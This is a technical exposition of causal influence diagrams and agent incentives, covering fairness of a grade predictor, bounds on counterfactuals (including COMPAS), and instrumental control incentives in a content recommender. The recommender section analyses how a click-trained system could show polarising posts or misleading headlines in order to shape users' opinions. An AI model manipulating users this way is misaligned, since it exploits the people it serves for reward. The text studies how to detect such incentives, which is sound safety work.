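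For a doctor deciding what to recommend, then, independent noise is a demanding requirement that brings little benefit. She needs the extra functions of a SCIM only for questions about changes upstream of the decision, such as whether she would have given different advice if the patient's gene, and therefore a symptom she can see, had been different. Everitt and colleagues find canonical form too weak for such questions.

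## A grade predictor: the same data and two verdicts on fairness

A university wants to predict its applicants' grades so that it can decide whom to admit. It wants accurate predictions, but it does not want the predictor to treat applicants differently because of their gender or race. In this example from Everitt and colleagues, the predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school, but not race. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects only the prediction. The diagram has these arrows:

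- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The predicted grade is the decision and accuracy is the utility. The predictor takes gender as an input but not race. Does training it only for accuracy give it an incentive to respond to either?

### Which observations an optimal predictor needs

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on it would change the decision while the noise stayed the same. Arbitrary responses that only some optimal policies have don't count. For example, if two predictions are equally accurate for some applicants, one optimal predictor might choose between them by gender, but another would not, so gender would have no response incentive.

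A response incentive can be desirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, which designers want their AI system to respond to.

To find response incentives from the diagram alone, we first need to know which observations could improve the decision. This requires *d-separation*, a test of whether one variable can carry information about another once we know the values of some set of variables Z. We look at every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Z blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

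1. The path contains a *collider*, a node W where two arrows meet (X → W ← Y), and neither W nor any of its descendants is in Z.
2. The path contains a chain (X → W → Y) or a fork (X ← W → Y) whose middle node W is in Z.
3. An endpoint of the path is in Z.

If Z blocks every path, it d-separates the two variables, and they are independent given Z in every probability distribution that fits the graph.

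In a chain or fork, knowing the middle node blocks the connection through it. Once we know a student's school, for example, the student's race gives no further information about their education. In a collider, knowing the middle node creates a connection. Accuracy is a collider between the predicted grade and the actual grade. Among students from one school, the prediction gives no information about the actual grade, but if we also learn that the prediction was right, we can infer the grade exactly from it.

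An observation X is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate X from every utility that the decision can affect:

X ⊥ U^D | (Pa^D ∪ {D}) \ {X},

where Pa^D are the observations and U^D are the utilities downstream of D. Otherwise X is *requisite*.

To test gender, we take the high school and the predicted grade as known. The path gender → predicted grade → accuracy is a chain, and knowing its middle node blocks it. The other path is gender → predicted grade ← high school → education → grade → accuracy. Knowing the predicted grade opens this path at the collider, but knowing the high school blocks it at the fork. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. To test the high school, we take gender and the predicted grade as known. Neither lies on the path high school → education → grade → accuracy, so this path stays open and the high school is requisite.

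The definition removes X itself from the set of known variables. Everitt and colleagues point out that an earlier criterion, by Nielsen and Jensen, kept X in the set. Taken literally, that criterion would classify the high school as useless to the predictor, because condition 3 would block every path from the high school.

A diagram's *minimal reduction* is the diagram without the arrows from nonrequisite observations to the decision. A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one SCIM with that diagram has it. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

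The grade predictor's minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender but keeps the path race → high school → predicted grade. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

### Counterfactual fairness

Everitt and colleagues connect this result to a definition of fairness that Kusner, Loftus, Russell and Silva proposed in 2017. A policy π is *counterfactually fair* with respect to a sensitive attribute A if

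Pr_π(D_a′ = d | pa^D, a) = Pr_π(D = d | pa^D, a)

for every decision d, every pair of attribute values a and a′, and every set of observations pa^D that can occur together with a. Take all the students of race a with a certain gender and school. The right-hand side is the distribution of their predicted grades, and the left-hand side is the distribution that the same students would have received if their race had been a′.

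The formula uses the school to pick out a group of students, but it does not hold their school fixed. In the hypothetical case, each student attends the school they would have attended if they had been of the other race. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, explain the idea as changing a person's race while keeping all other attributes the same, but their formula lets those attributes change. If we did hold the school fixed, the grade predictor could never be unfair with respect to race, because the school is its only input that race affects.

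Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any SCIM with one decision, A has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to A. One direction has a short proof. If A has no response incentive, some optimal policy makes the same decision under every intervention on A, so the distribution of its decisions also stays the same.

The other direction is harder because a random policy can respond to race and still be counterfactually fair. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin for each student, and predicts a high grade on heads for students from one school and on tails for students from the other. With the same toss, a student would have received the opposite prediction at the other school, so the policy responds to race if race affects which school a student attends. But the policy is still counterfactually fair, because counterfactual fairness compares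 only the distributions of predictions, and the chance of a high prediction is one half at both schools.

The proof therefore starts with any optimal policy that is fair and replaces its randomness with a fixed rule. We put the predictions in some order, and in each situation the new policy makes the first prediction that the random policy could have made. Because the random policy is fair, an intervention on race doesn't change which predictions it could make, so the new policy does not respond to race. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal random policy mixes only predictions that are equally good.

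Kusner and colleagues used a more permissive test, in which a decision can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. Gender and race are both ancestors of the predicted grade, so a badly designed predictor could be unfair with respect to either. The response incentive criterion distinguishes the two attributes, because training for accuracy can reward unfairness only with respect to race. Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the high school from the predictor's inputs, which leaves no path from race to the prediction.

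Asking what further information the predictor could use would not have revealed this problem, because race has no value of information in the original design. Once the school is known, race adds nothing about the grade. After the redesign, race can have value of information, so a predictor that gained access to it would use it. Everitt and colleagues warn that a predictor can gain this access by accident if race unexpectedly correlates with another input.

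### A coin and two school lotteries

Whether a particular model has a response incentive on race depends on its functions and noise, which the data may not determine. In the bet on a fair coin, for example, winning is independent of the call but still responsive to it. Heckerman and Shachter prove that a variable unresponsive to a decision is also independent of it, and use the bet to show that the converse is false.

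In this example, a student's race, A, replaces the call, and the student's school, W, replaces the win. A is 0 or 1, and W is 1 for a strong school and 0 for a weak one. For simplicity, we assume that students from the strong school always get high grades and the others always get low ones. Every optimal predictor then predicts a high grade when W is 1 and a low grade when W is 0.

Consider two towns that assign children to schools by tossing a fair coin, ε_W, for each child:

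- The one-list town sends a child to the strong school on heads and to the weak school on tails, whatever the child's race. Its function is W = ε_W, with heads as 1.
- The two-list town keeps a separate list for each race. Heads sends children of race 1 to the strong school and children of race 0 to the weak school, and tails does the reverse. Its function is W = A on heads and W = 1 − A on tails.

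In the two-list town, every child would have gone to the other school if the child's race had been different and the toss the same. An optimal predictor predicts high for students at the strong school and low for the others, so every student would also have received the other prediction. For example, a student of race 1 at the strong school gets a high prediction with probability 1, but that probability would have been 0 if the student's race had been 0. Every optimal policy is therefore counterfactually unfair. In the one-list town, race makes no difference to any child's school, so no optimal policy is counterfactually unfair.

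A researcher cannot tell the towns apart by studying race and school. In both towns, half the children of each race attend each school. Setting a child's race, if such an intervention is possible, would leave the chance of attending the strong school at one half, and setting the school would not affect race. Records of grades and predictions would not help her either, since these depend only on the school.

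In the lecture example, two rival rules for attendance gave different percentages for the same counterfactual question. Changing the rule for the school lotteries reverses the verdict on whether the training objective rewards unfairness.

The researcher could tell the towns apart if she saw the coin tosses or read the rules. But most children do not get their school from a lottery. The noise ε_W then stands for things like the parents' jobs, local rents and whether a school had a place available, and nobody has written down how these would have combined with a different race. The modeller therefore has to make a choice that she cannot check against any record. Modelling how a language model samples its text involves a similar choice.

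The two-list rule also doesn't seem to wrong anyone, provided that nobody knew the tosses when writing it. Every child had the same chance of attending the strong school. A child at the weak school could truthfully complain that the other list would have been better, but children of both races could do so equally often. In this case counterfactual fairness seems too sensitive to how the town uses its coin.

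The two-list function also resembles the model that Everitt and colleagues use to prove that a suitable path is enough for a response incentive. In the grade predictor, their construction would make the school the product of race and a random sign, −1 or 1. If race could only be −1 or 1, this would be the two-list rule in other notation. In the proof, race is normally 1, and the intervention sets it to 0, so the school becomes 0 and no longer gives the predictor any information. An experiment could detect that effect, but no experiment on race and school could detect the effect in the two-list town.

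### How many students would have attended the other school?

The two towns are a special case because race and school are unrelated in the data. Suppose instead that the chance of attending the strong school is 0.7 for students of race 1 and 0.4 for students of race 0. How many students would have attended the other school if their race had been different?

The mapping variable W(A) has four values, one for each way a student's school could depend on race. Let p be the share of students who would attend the strong school with either race. A total share of 0.7 would attend it with race 1, so 0.7 − p would attend it only with race 1. The total with race 0 is 0.4, so 0.4 − p would attend it only with race 0. The remaining students would attend the weak school with either race, and their share is 1 − p − (0.7 − p) − (0.4 − p) = p − 0.1.

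No share can be negative, so p must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. The share of students whose school would differ is (0.7 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 1.1 − 2p, which can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The table shows both extremes and, between them, the case where a student's two possible schools are independent.

| Value of W(A) | Share | p = 0.1 | p = 0.28 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong school with either race | p | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
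| strong school only with race 1 | 0.7 − p | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| strong school only with race 0 | 0.4 − p | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 |
| weak school with either race | p − 0.1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| **school would differ** | 1.1 − 2p | **0.90** | **0.54** | **0.30** |

All three columns fit the same data, and so does every value of p between them. In general, if the chances are p₁ and p₀, the share lies between |p₁ − p₀| and the smaller of p₁ + p₀ and 2 − p₁ − p₀. In the two towns both chances are 0.5, so the share can be anywhere from 0 (the one-list town) to 1 (the two-list town).

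When the two chances differ, the lower limit is above zero. In every model that fits the data, some students would then have attended another school had their race been different, and every optimal predictor is unfair. An auditor who accepts the diagram and finds that race affects the chance of attending the strong school can therefore conclude that maximizing accuracy makes a predictor unfair, but finding no such effect would not show that the predictor is fair.

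The answer is less definite for particular groups of students. Race is independent of the noise, so the four kinds of student are equally common in both races, and we can calculate the limits for each group:

| Group | Share whose school would differ | Range |
|---|---|---|
| race 1, strong school | (0.7 − p) / 0.7 | 0.43 to 0.86 |
| race 1, weak school | (0.4 − p) / 0.3 | 0 to 1 |
| race 0, strong school | (0.4 − p) / 0.4 | 0 to 0.75 |
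| race 0, weak school | (0.7 − p) / 0.6 | 0.50 to 1 |

The data don't determine whether an applicant of race 1 from the weak school would have received a better prediction if her race had been 0. They are compatible with the answer being yes for every such applicant or no for all of them. For an applicant of race 0 from the same school, the chance that race affected her prediction is at least one half.

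If we also assume that no student would attend the strong school with race 0 but not with race 1, these ranges narrow to single values: p = 0.4, and 30 per cent of students would have attended the other school. This is like assuming that none of the doctor's patients is a defier. The assumption may be plausible where race 1 is privileged, but we cannot confirm it from the data on race and school.

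### What the diagram can settle

The graphical criterion gives a stronger result for gender than for race. No choice of functions and independent noise can give gender a response incentive in this diagram, because there is always an optimal policy that uses only requisite observations. For race, the criterion shows only that some model with this diagram has the incentive. The one-list and two-list towns share the diagram, since a function can ignore one of its inputs, but only the two-list town has the incentive. A positive result therefore needs further investigation to determine whether a particular model has the incentive.

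The guarantee also covers the suggested redesign. If the predictor loses access to the school, race has no response incentive, whatever the functions are. However, this can make the predictor much less accurate. With the chances 0.7 and 0.4 and equal numbers of both races, 55 per cent of students attend the strong school. In this simplified example, a predictor with access to the school is always right, but without it the best policy is to predict a high grade for everyone, which is right 55 per cent of the time.

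If this predictor gains access to race, it can predict high grades for race 1 and low grades for race 0, and be right 65 per cent of the time. The prediction then copies race directly, so every student would have received the opposite prediction if their race had been different. The data are enough to establish this, because it does not depend on how race affects the school.

These conclusions assume that the arrows are correct. Everitt and colleagues show in an appendix the effect of reversing an arrow between two variables upstream of the decision. In the grade predictor, the corresponding change makes school a cause of race. With suitable probabilities, the reversed diagram gives the same joint distribution under every policy. Both diagrams satisfy Heckerman and Shachter's canonical form, because the prediction affects neither race nor school. But race can have a response incentive only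 if the arrow runs from race to school. When the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, an experiment that set race could determine the arrow's direction but not p.

One could also choose a definition of fairness that does not depend on p. Everitt and colleagues note that we can ask of any definition whether every optimal policy violates it. Suppose the university requires only that students of both races receive high predictions equally often. Copying the school satisfies this in both towns, but would fail it by 30 percentage points if the chances were 0.7 and 0.4. We can calculate these figures without any assumptions about functions or noise.

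### Dawid's objection

Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, objects to the idea behind all these shares, that a student has one school for each possible race and that both exist together. In his example, he has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. Y is the logarithm of the time the headache will last. Its mean is μ₁ if he takes the aspirin and μ₀ if he does not, and its variance is σ² in both cases. He needs only these two distributions to decide.

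A structural model can add potential responses, Y₁ = μ₁ + E₁ and Y₀ = μ₀ + E₀, whose errors each have variance σ² and have correlation ρ. The average effect of aspirin is μ₁ − μ₀ for any value of ρ, but the effect on a single headache, Y₁ − Y₀, has variance 2(1 − ρ)σ². If ρ = 1, the variance is zero and aspirin changes every headache by the same amount. If ρ = −1, the variance is 4σ² and the effect may differ greatly from one headache to another. No trial can estimate ρ, since nobody can both treat a headache and leave it untreated. The unknown share p has the same role in the school example.

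Dawid divides causal conclusions into "sheep", which depend only on the separate distributions of Y₁ and Y₀, and "goats", which also depend on how the two are related. He warns that a fully specified model gives a definite answer to a goat question, and its users may not notice that another model with the same observable consequences gives a different one. One of his examples is a 1935 dispute between the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher about agricultural experiments. Neyman argued that the standard test for certain designs was valid only if a treatment had the same effect on every plot. Because no observation could show whether it did, Dawid classes Neyman's analysis as a goat.

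His alternative replaces potential responses with *regimes*, the different circumstances in which data can arise. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, describes them with a regime variable that has no probability distribution. In the school example it would be F_A, with three values. When F_A = 1 or F_A = 0, someone sets the student's race to that value, and when F_A = ∅, nobody intervenes. A causal assumption then becomes a claim that some distribution is the same in several regimes. For example,

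W ⊥ F_A | A

means that the chance of attending the strong school, given a student's race, does not depend on whether someone set the race or it arose naturally. If we accept this, the observed chances of 0.7 and 0.4 are also the chances under intervention, and race 1 raises the chance of the strong school by 0.3 on average.

This model contains one variable for the school, and each student is in one regime, so it cannot express "students whose school would have differed". It therefore represents the one-list and two-list towns identically. Dawid considers this an advantage, because he thinks mathematical expressions without a counterpart in the real world are unnecessary at best and dangerously misleading at worst.

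Dawid's regime variables look much like the atomic interventions of Heckerman and Shachter, which also have an idle value. But Heckerman and Shachter build on Savage's states of the world, which specify what would happen under every option and so contain the joint responses that he wants to avoid.

Balke and Pearl derived limits on the effect of a treatment in trials where patients do not always comply, assuming that each patient's behaviour and recovery were deterministic functions. Dawid reports that he later derived such limits with his own approach, without this assumption. However, the limits apply to what would happen on average if everyone took the treatment, which is a quantity of the kind Dawid calls a sheep.

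The reply to Dawid is that some questions are about one person and require both responses. A rejected applicant wants to know whether her race made the difference. A family wants to know whether a drug harmed a patient who would otherwise have recovered, and a court may have to decide whether the doctor is to blame. Counterfactual fairness also requires both responses, because it depends on what would have happened to a student with a known race and school if that student's race had been different. The regime model gives the distribution of schools when someone sets students' race, but it cannot connect that distribution to the school this student actually attended.

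Dawid concedes much of this. He distinguishes the effects of causes, such as what aspirin will do for a headache, from the causes of effects, such as what caused a past injury. He thinks some form of counterfactual reasoning is unavoidable for the causes of effects, which he associates with legal responsibility and blame. He objects that other writers use the same mathematics for both and underestimate how hard the causes of effects are to model.

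So the disagreement is partly about what kind of question fairness is. A university choosing between two predictors can compare how often each gives high predictions to students of each race, and Dawid's approach is enough for that. An applicant with a complaint needs the counterfactual, even if the best available answer is "between 0 and 1".

Response incentives fall between these cases because a designer asks about them before anyone has been harmed, yet their definition compares two decisions with the same noise. One could weaken the definition to require only that an intervention on race change the distribution of predictions under every optimal policy. This would give the same result as the original definition when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4, and there would be no incentive in either town. The weaker definition would also exclude any real unfairness to individuals that cancelled out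 across a group.

### Calculating the limits for a real system

For a model with more variables than race and school, a computer has to find the limits. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) states the general problem as finding the smallest and largest value of a counterfactual probability over all structural models that reproduce the observed distribution and satisfy stated assumptions. The school example is a simple case with one unknown, p. It is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve easily, because the share 1.1 − 2p and the restrictions on p are all linear. The paper investigates when the general problem is also a linear program.

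Rho and colleagues apply the idea to COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They have data on defendants' race, sex, age, current charge and previous offences, but they don't know the functions that produced the scores or the criminal records. Each variable has two values, and a score above 5 out of 10 counts as high.

Rho and colleagues first use an algorithm to find causal diagrams compatible with the data and exclude those that contradict background knowledge, such as a diagram in which a criminal charge affects someone's race. They then replace each unobserved variable with one that has a limited number of values. They prove that this loses nothing if there are enough values, for example 17 when four two-valued variables are involved. The reason is similar to the one that let us sort the doctor's patients into four kinds. Finally, a program repeatedly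 draws noise distributions and functions that fit the data and calculates the fairness measure for each draw. They keep 4,000 draws and report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

For sex, they estimate how much a woman's chance of a high score would change if she were a man:

| Present charge | Previous offences | Change in the chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| misdemeanour | 2 or fewer | +0.08 to +0.47 |
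| felony | 2 or fewer | −0.06 to +0.31 |
| misdemeanour | more than 2 | −0.36 to +0.07 |
| felony | more than 2 | −0.41 to −0.02 |

Two of the four ranges include zero, so for those women even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Of the other two ranges, one is entirely positive and the other entirely negative.

Rho and colleagues' diagram has no directed path from race to the COMPAS score. This alone makes COMPAS counterfactually fair with respect to race, because changing a defendant's race in the model would not change the score. Yet African-American defendants received high scores about 25 percentage points more often than others. In the model, this whole difference comes from unobserved common causes of race and the score, and Rho and colleagues suggest the area where a defendant lives as such a cause. They still regard the difference as unfair, because the score is the output of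 an algorithm and nobody knows all the common causes. Their finding of counterfactual fairness depends on the absence of certain arrows from the diagram, which they inferred from a few two-valued variables.

The ranges in the table also depend on the prior probability the program assigns to each noise distribution and function. In the school example, someone who considers every p between 0.1 and 0.4 equally likely would report a 95 per cent range of 0.315 to 0.885 for the share of students whose school would differ. Someone who thinks higher values of p are more likely would report a range closer to 0.3. More data on race and school would not resolve their disagreement, because the data are equally probable under every p. Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest draws to approximate the worst case. Everyone who accepts the diagram can agree on the true limits, because these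 do not depend on the prior for p.

Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, remove the need for a complete diagram. They observe that a counterfactual question implies a partial order of the variables. For example, asking which school a student would have attended if their race were different assumes that race comes before school. They show that such an order is enough to turn the calculation into a linear program, even for nested counterfactuals.

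Fewer assumptions can make the limits much wider. The range from 0.3 to 0.9 relied on the diagram's assumption that no unobserved factor affects both race and school. If family background may affect both, the schools of race 0 students no longer show which schools race 1 students would have attended if their race had been 0. Given only the observed races and schools, the share whose school would differ could then be anything from 0 to 1.

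## A content recommender: does the system use its choice to change opinions?

A social media platform trains a system to choose posts for its users and rewards it for clicks. The designers want posts that suit each user's interests, but they don't want the system to show people polarising content so that they click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues represent the problem with a diagram that has these arrows:

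- original opinions → model of original opinions → posts
- original opinions → influenced opinions → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions
- posts → clicks

The system decides which posts to show, and its utility is the clicks. Before choosing, it sees a model of the user's original opinions, called the profile. The posts may then change those opinions, and the clicks depend on the resulting opinions.

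The worry comes from a talk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which Carey and colleagues quote. He says that reinforcement learning changes the state of the world to maximise reward, and that for a recommender this state is the user's brain. For example, it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on, so a system could get more clicks by first making its users emotional. This is a hypothesis about real systems, but the diagram can show whether the training objective would reward such behaviour.

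### What would be worth controlling

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could obtain more utility by choosing how that variable behaves. Everitt and colleagues define it as positive for X when

max_π E_π[U] < max_(π, g) E_π[U_g],

where U is total utility and g is a soft intervention on X, that is, a new function for X with the same inputs as the old one. The agent may choose a new policy to suit the new function.

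Suppose half of all users like politics, the profile is right about 80 per cent of users in either group, and posts change nobody's opinion. Users click on a post exactly when it matches their interests. A system that follows the profile then gets clicks from 80 per cent of users. If it could replace the profile's function with one that copies each user's real interest, it would get clicks from all of them, so the profile has value of control. Fixing the profile at a constant would lower the click rate to 50 per cent, so a definition that allowed only constant functions would miss this case.

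A diagram admits value of control for X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, had already proved this criterion under the name "intervention incentive". They point out that control can help by improving the agent's information if the path runs through the decision, like the one from the profile, or by changing the utility directly if the path avoids the decision, like the one from influenced opinions.

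All four variables other than the posts meet the criterion, including the users' original opinions. Controlling those opinions would be very useful, because a platform whose users all had the same known opinion could always show the right post. But no choice of posts can change what users thought before seeing them. To predict what the system will do, we need a concept that accounts for this limit.

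### Changing one effect of a post

An *instrumental control incentive* on X exists in a decision context pa^D (a particular set of observed values) if, for every optimal policy π*,

E_π*[U_(X_d) | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D].

The right-hand side is the agent's ordinary expected utility. The left-hand side is a nested counterfactual in which the agent still makes its own choice, but X takes the value it would have had under the decision d. The 2021 definition does not specify d. Carey and colleagues had required only that some alternative decision make a difference, and the examples below use that requirement.

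Here is a small recommender with invented numbers. The system shows every user the same post, which is either political (D = 1) or apolitical (D = 0). A fifth of users are interested in politics from the start, which we write as ε_O = 1. The political post makes everybody interested, so

O = 1 if D = 1 or ε_O = 1, and O = 0 otherwise.

A user clicks when the post matches the resulting opinion, so U = 1 if D = O and U = 0 otherwise.

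If the system shows the political post, everyone becomes interested in politics and clicks on it, which gives an expected utility of 1. If it shows the apolitical post, opinions stay as they were, and the 80 per cent who are not interested in politics click on it. The political post is therefore the optimal choice.

Now let opinion alone behave as though the system had shown the apolitical post. Users still see the political post, but only the original fifth are interested in it, so utility falls from 1 to 0.2. Opinion therefore has an instrumental control incentive. Doing the same for each combination gives four values:

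| Post that users see | Opinion as after the apolitical post | Opinion as after the political post |
|---|---|---|
| apolitical | 0.8 | 0 |
| political | 0.2 | 1 |

Only the values 0.8 and 1 can occur in practice. The small difference between them combines two large, opposite effects. Switching to the political post while opinions stay the same loses 0.6, because most users don't want it. The change in opinions then adds 0.8.

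Everitt, Fox and colleagues later described the same operation by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the variable in question, and the other has all the other effects. If the first copy affects utility, the variable has an instrumental control incentive. In the table, the copy that acts through opinion selects the column, and the other copy selects the row.

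Some platforms might be able to separate the copies in practice. Suppose a system uses one setting for both a morning feed, which shapes opinions, and an evening feed, which collects clicks. An experimenter could make the morning feed apolitical and the evening feed political. If the morning feed affects the evening's clicks only through opinion, and the evening feed comes too late to change opinion, the click rate would be the 0.2 in the table.

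Opinion has no value of control in this model, because the system already gets a click from every user and no new function for opinion could improve on that. Everitt and colleagues present the instrumental control incentive as a refinement of value of control, which is true of diagrams. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility, and the part of that path from X to the utility is enough for the diagram to admit value of control. A particular model, however, can have the incentive without value of control, because the agent may already do as well as any further control over X would allow.

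The proof of the criterion is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X_d equals X in every state of the world, and if no path leads from X to a utility, changing X does not change utility, so the two expectations are equal in either case. For the converse, where a path runs from the decision through X to a utility, Carey and colleagues build a model in which every variable on that path copies the one before it and all other variables are 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, and letting X behave as though the decision had been 0 reduces utility to 0.

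In the recommender's diagram, only the influenced opinions and the clicks lie on such a path, so the criterion excludes the original opinions and the profile.

### Using an effect and merely having it

The definition of an incentive requires only that the two expectations differ. The agent need not make its choice for the sake of the effect, although the word "incentive" suggests that it does.

Imagine a recommender that can write an honest headline or a misleading one. Misleading headlines attract clicks but destroy readers' trust, and distrustful readers click less. Say the honest headline gets clicks from 50 per cent of readers, while the misleading one gets 60 per cent, and would get 90 per cent if readers still trusted the site. The system chooses the misleading headline. If it could do so while trust stayed as it would be after the honest one, utility would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, so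 trust has an instrumental control incentive. But the system would do better if it kept readers' trust, so it doesn't mislead them in order to lose it.

A different test, which Everitt and colleagues attribute to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, is whether the agent would act differently if its decision did not influence the variable. The agent in the headline example would make the same choice, because 90 per cent is still better than 50. But the small recommender would switch to the apolitical post, because the political one would get only 20 per cent of clicks if users kept their original opinions.

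The two tests lead to the same graphical criterion but can disagree about a particular model. If 70 per cent of users are interested in politics from the start, instead of 20 per cent, the political post still converts the others and gets a click from everyone, while the apolitical post gets clicks from 30 per cent. The political post's utility falls from 1 to 0.7 if opinions are held as they would be after the apolitical post, so the instrumental control incentive remains. But a system that could not change opinions would also show the political post, since 0.7 is more than 0.3, so the change in opinion is useful to the system but is not the reason for its choice.

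Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this difference when they discuss an earlier account of intention by Kleiman-Weiner and others. They call that account more refined because it includes only the variables that determine what an optimal agent does, but they say it lacks a proper formal definition. For a designer who fears manipulation, the intention test is closer to the everyday meaning of "using" opinions, but the broader definition is safer as a warning because a small change in the numbers can turn a useful by-product into the reason for the choice.

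An instrumental control incentive also depends on the average effect, so there is no incentive if a change in opinion makes some users click more and others click less by the same total amount. A response incentive exists if the decision would differ in even one state of the world.

### Can an experiment measure it?

Everitt and colleagues note that an instrumental control incentive corresponds to what Pearl called a *natural indirect effect* in 2001, the effect of one variable on another through a third. Statisticians who study mediation try to estimate such effects, such as how much of a treatment's benefit comes through lower blood pressure. Their results help determine when a platform could measure the incentive and when it depends on structural functions that no experiment can reveal.

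Suppose the optimal policy always chooses d*, and that the noise terms for opinion and clicks are independent. Then

E[U_(O_d)] = Σ_o E[U | do(D = d*, O = o)] × P(O = o | do(D = d)).

This is a form of the *mediation formula*. The noise ε_O determines what a user would think after post d. A separate noise term determines whether that user would click, given the post d* and some opinion o. Because the two noise terms are independent, we can multiply the chance of each opinion by the click rate for that opinion and add the products. For the small recommender this gives 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.2, as before.

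The formula depends on the separate distributions of O_0 and O_1, a user's two possible opinions, but not on their joint distribution. The share of users whose opinion the post changes therefore matters only through those separate distributions. In the school example, the response incentive depended on how many students would have attended another school had their race been different, which the data could not determine. Here, two sets of functions that give the same results in every experiment also give the same answer about the incentive, provided the noise is independent.

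But some of the experiments have to set opinion. In the small recommender, nobody sees the political post and remains uninterested in politics, so experiments that set only the post cannot show whether such a person would click on it. We assumed they would not. If they did, each policy would still produce the same clicks and opinions, but the nested counterfactual would be 1 instead of 0.2 and the incentive would disappear.

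This difficulty is milder when the political post only sometimes changes a user's mind. A platform could then assign posts at random, ask users for their opinions afterwards, and compare the clicks of people who saw the same post but ended up with different opinions. The comparison is fair only if nothing else affects both opinion and clicking. If age affects both, for example, the platform can apply the formula separately to each age group and average the results, because the posts do not change anyone's age.

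Mood is harder to deal with, because the posts can change it. Suppose that half of all users are annoyed afterwards, whichever post they see. Annoyed users take a hard line in politics and calm users take a moderate one. Users never click on the apolitical post. They click on the political one only if their opinion matches their mood, as it does for annoyed hard-liners and calm moderates. Everyone therefore clicks on the political post.

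To find out whether opinion has an instrumental control incentive, we let opinion behave as it would after the apolitical post, while the political post has its usual effect on mood. We therefore need each user's mood after both posts. Two different rules fit the facts so far:

- **Steady moods.** Half of the users are annoyed whatever they see, and the rest are always calm. Opinions are then the same after either post, everyone still clicks, and there is no incentive.
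- **Contrary moods.** Political posts annoy half of the users and calm them if they are absent, while apolitical posts annoy only the other half. Everyone's opinion would then be the opposite of what their mood requires, utility would fall from 1 to 0, and there is an incentive.

No experiment that sets the post, the mood or the opinion can distinguish these rules, because under both rules half of the users are annoyed after each post, and opinion and clicks depend on mood in the same way. If some users follow one rule and the rest follow the other, the nested counterfactual equals the share of users with steady moods, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

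The mediation literature calls a variable like mood a *recanting witness*. The decision affects mood, which affects utility both through the variable in question, here opinion, and by another route. The nested counterfactual requires mood to have one value when determining opinion and another when determining clicks. This problem does not arise when the variable in question is mood itself. If mood had the value it would have had after users saw the apolitical post, and this value were used for both effects, opinions would respond to it and everyone would click under either rule.

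The diagram at the start of this section has no recanting witness only because it omits mood. In real users, mood still affects both opinion and clicks, so omitting it makes the noise terms for opinion and clicks dependent, which a SCIM does not allow. When there is a recanting witness, data may at best provide limits like those for the school example.

### Two diagrams that agree about every policy

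Everitt and colleagues use two pairs of diagrams in an appendix to argue that canonical form is too weak for incentive analysis. We can give the first pair a concrete meaning by adding functions to it. A user's interest in politics, O, can be 0, 1 or 2. The system can show a post of strength 0 or 1, and interest simply follows the post, O = D. The number of clicks, U, has a different cause in each diagram:

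- In the *opinion diagram*, clicks depend on interest, with U = O. The arrows are D → O → U.
- In the *direct diagram*, clicks depend on the post, with U = D. The arrows are D → O and D → U.

The two diagrams give the same posts, interests and clicks under every policy, because all three always have the same value. Both diagrams are in canonical form, since every variable that the decision affects is downstream of the decision and is a deterministic function of its own parents.

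The two diagrams give different results for both kinds of incentive. In the opinion diagram, an intervention that raised interest to 2 would produce two clicks instead of one, so interest has value of control. If interest took the value it has after the weaker post, clicks would fall from one to none, so interest also has an instrumental control incentive. In the direct diagram, interest has neither, because changing it does not affect clicks. If interest does cause clicks, only the opinion diagram shows the correct incentives.

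The second pair differs in the direction of an arrow upstream of the decision. In the school example, reversing the arrow from race to school removed the response incentive, and such a change can also remove value of control. Suppose a recommender sees a user's last search, X, which always matches the user's real interest, Y. Y is equally likely to be political or apolitical. The system earns 2 for following a political search, 1 for following an apolitical one and nothing for a mismatch, so it earns 1.5 on average if it always follows the search. If interest determines the search, making everyone interested in politics would raise this average to 2, so interest has value of control. If the search determined interest instead, each policy would lead to the same searches and rewards as before, but interest would have no value of control.

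Everitt and colleagues describe both diagrams in this pair as causal in Heckerman and Shachter's weaker sense. The 2019 preprint had already noted that the literature on influence diagrams often requires arrows to be causal only among the descendants of decisions, and the reversed arrow lies outside that region. The first pair shows that the weaker requirement can fail among those descendants too.

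Heckerman and Shachter could reply that the missing information is about something the decision-maker cannot do. A platform that can only choose posts will make the same choice with either diagram and get the same clicks and opinions. If some other procedure can change O without changing the posts, it belongs in the model as an atomic intervention. Once we add it, clicks respond to it in the opinion diagram but not in the direct one. Everitt and colleagues accept that adding a decision as a parent of every variable makes this kind of diagram fully causal.

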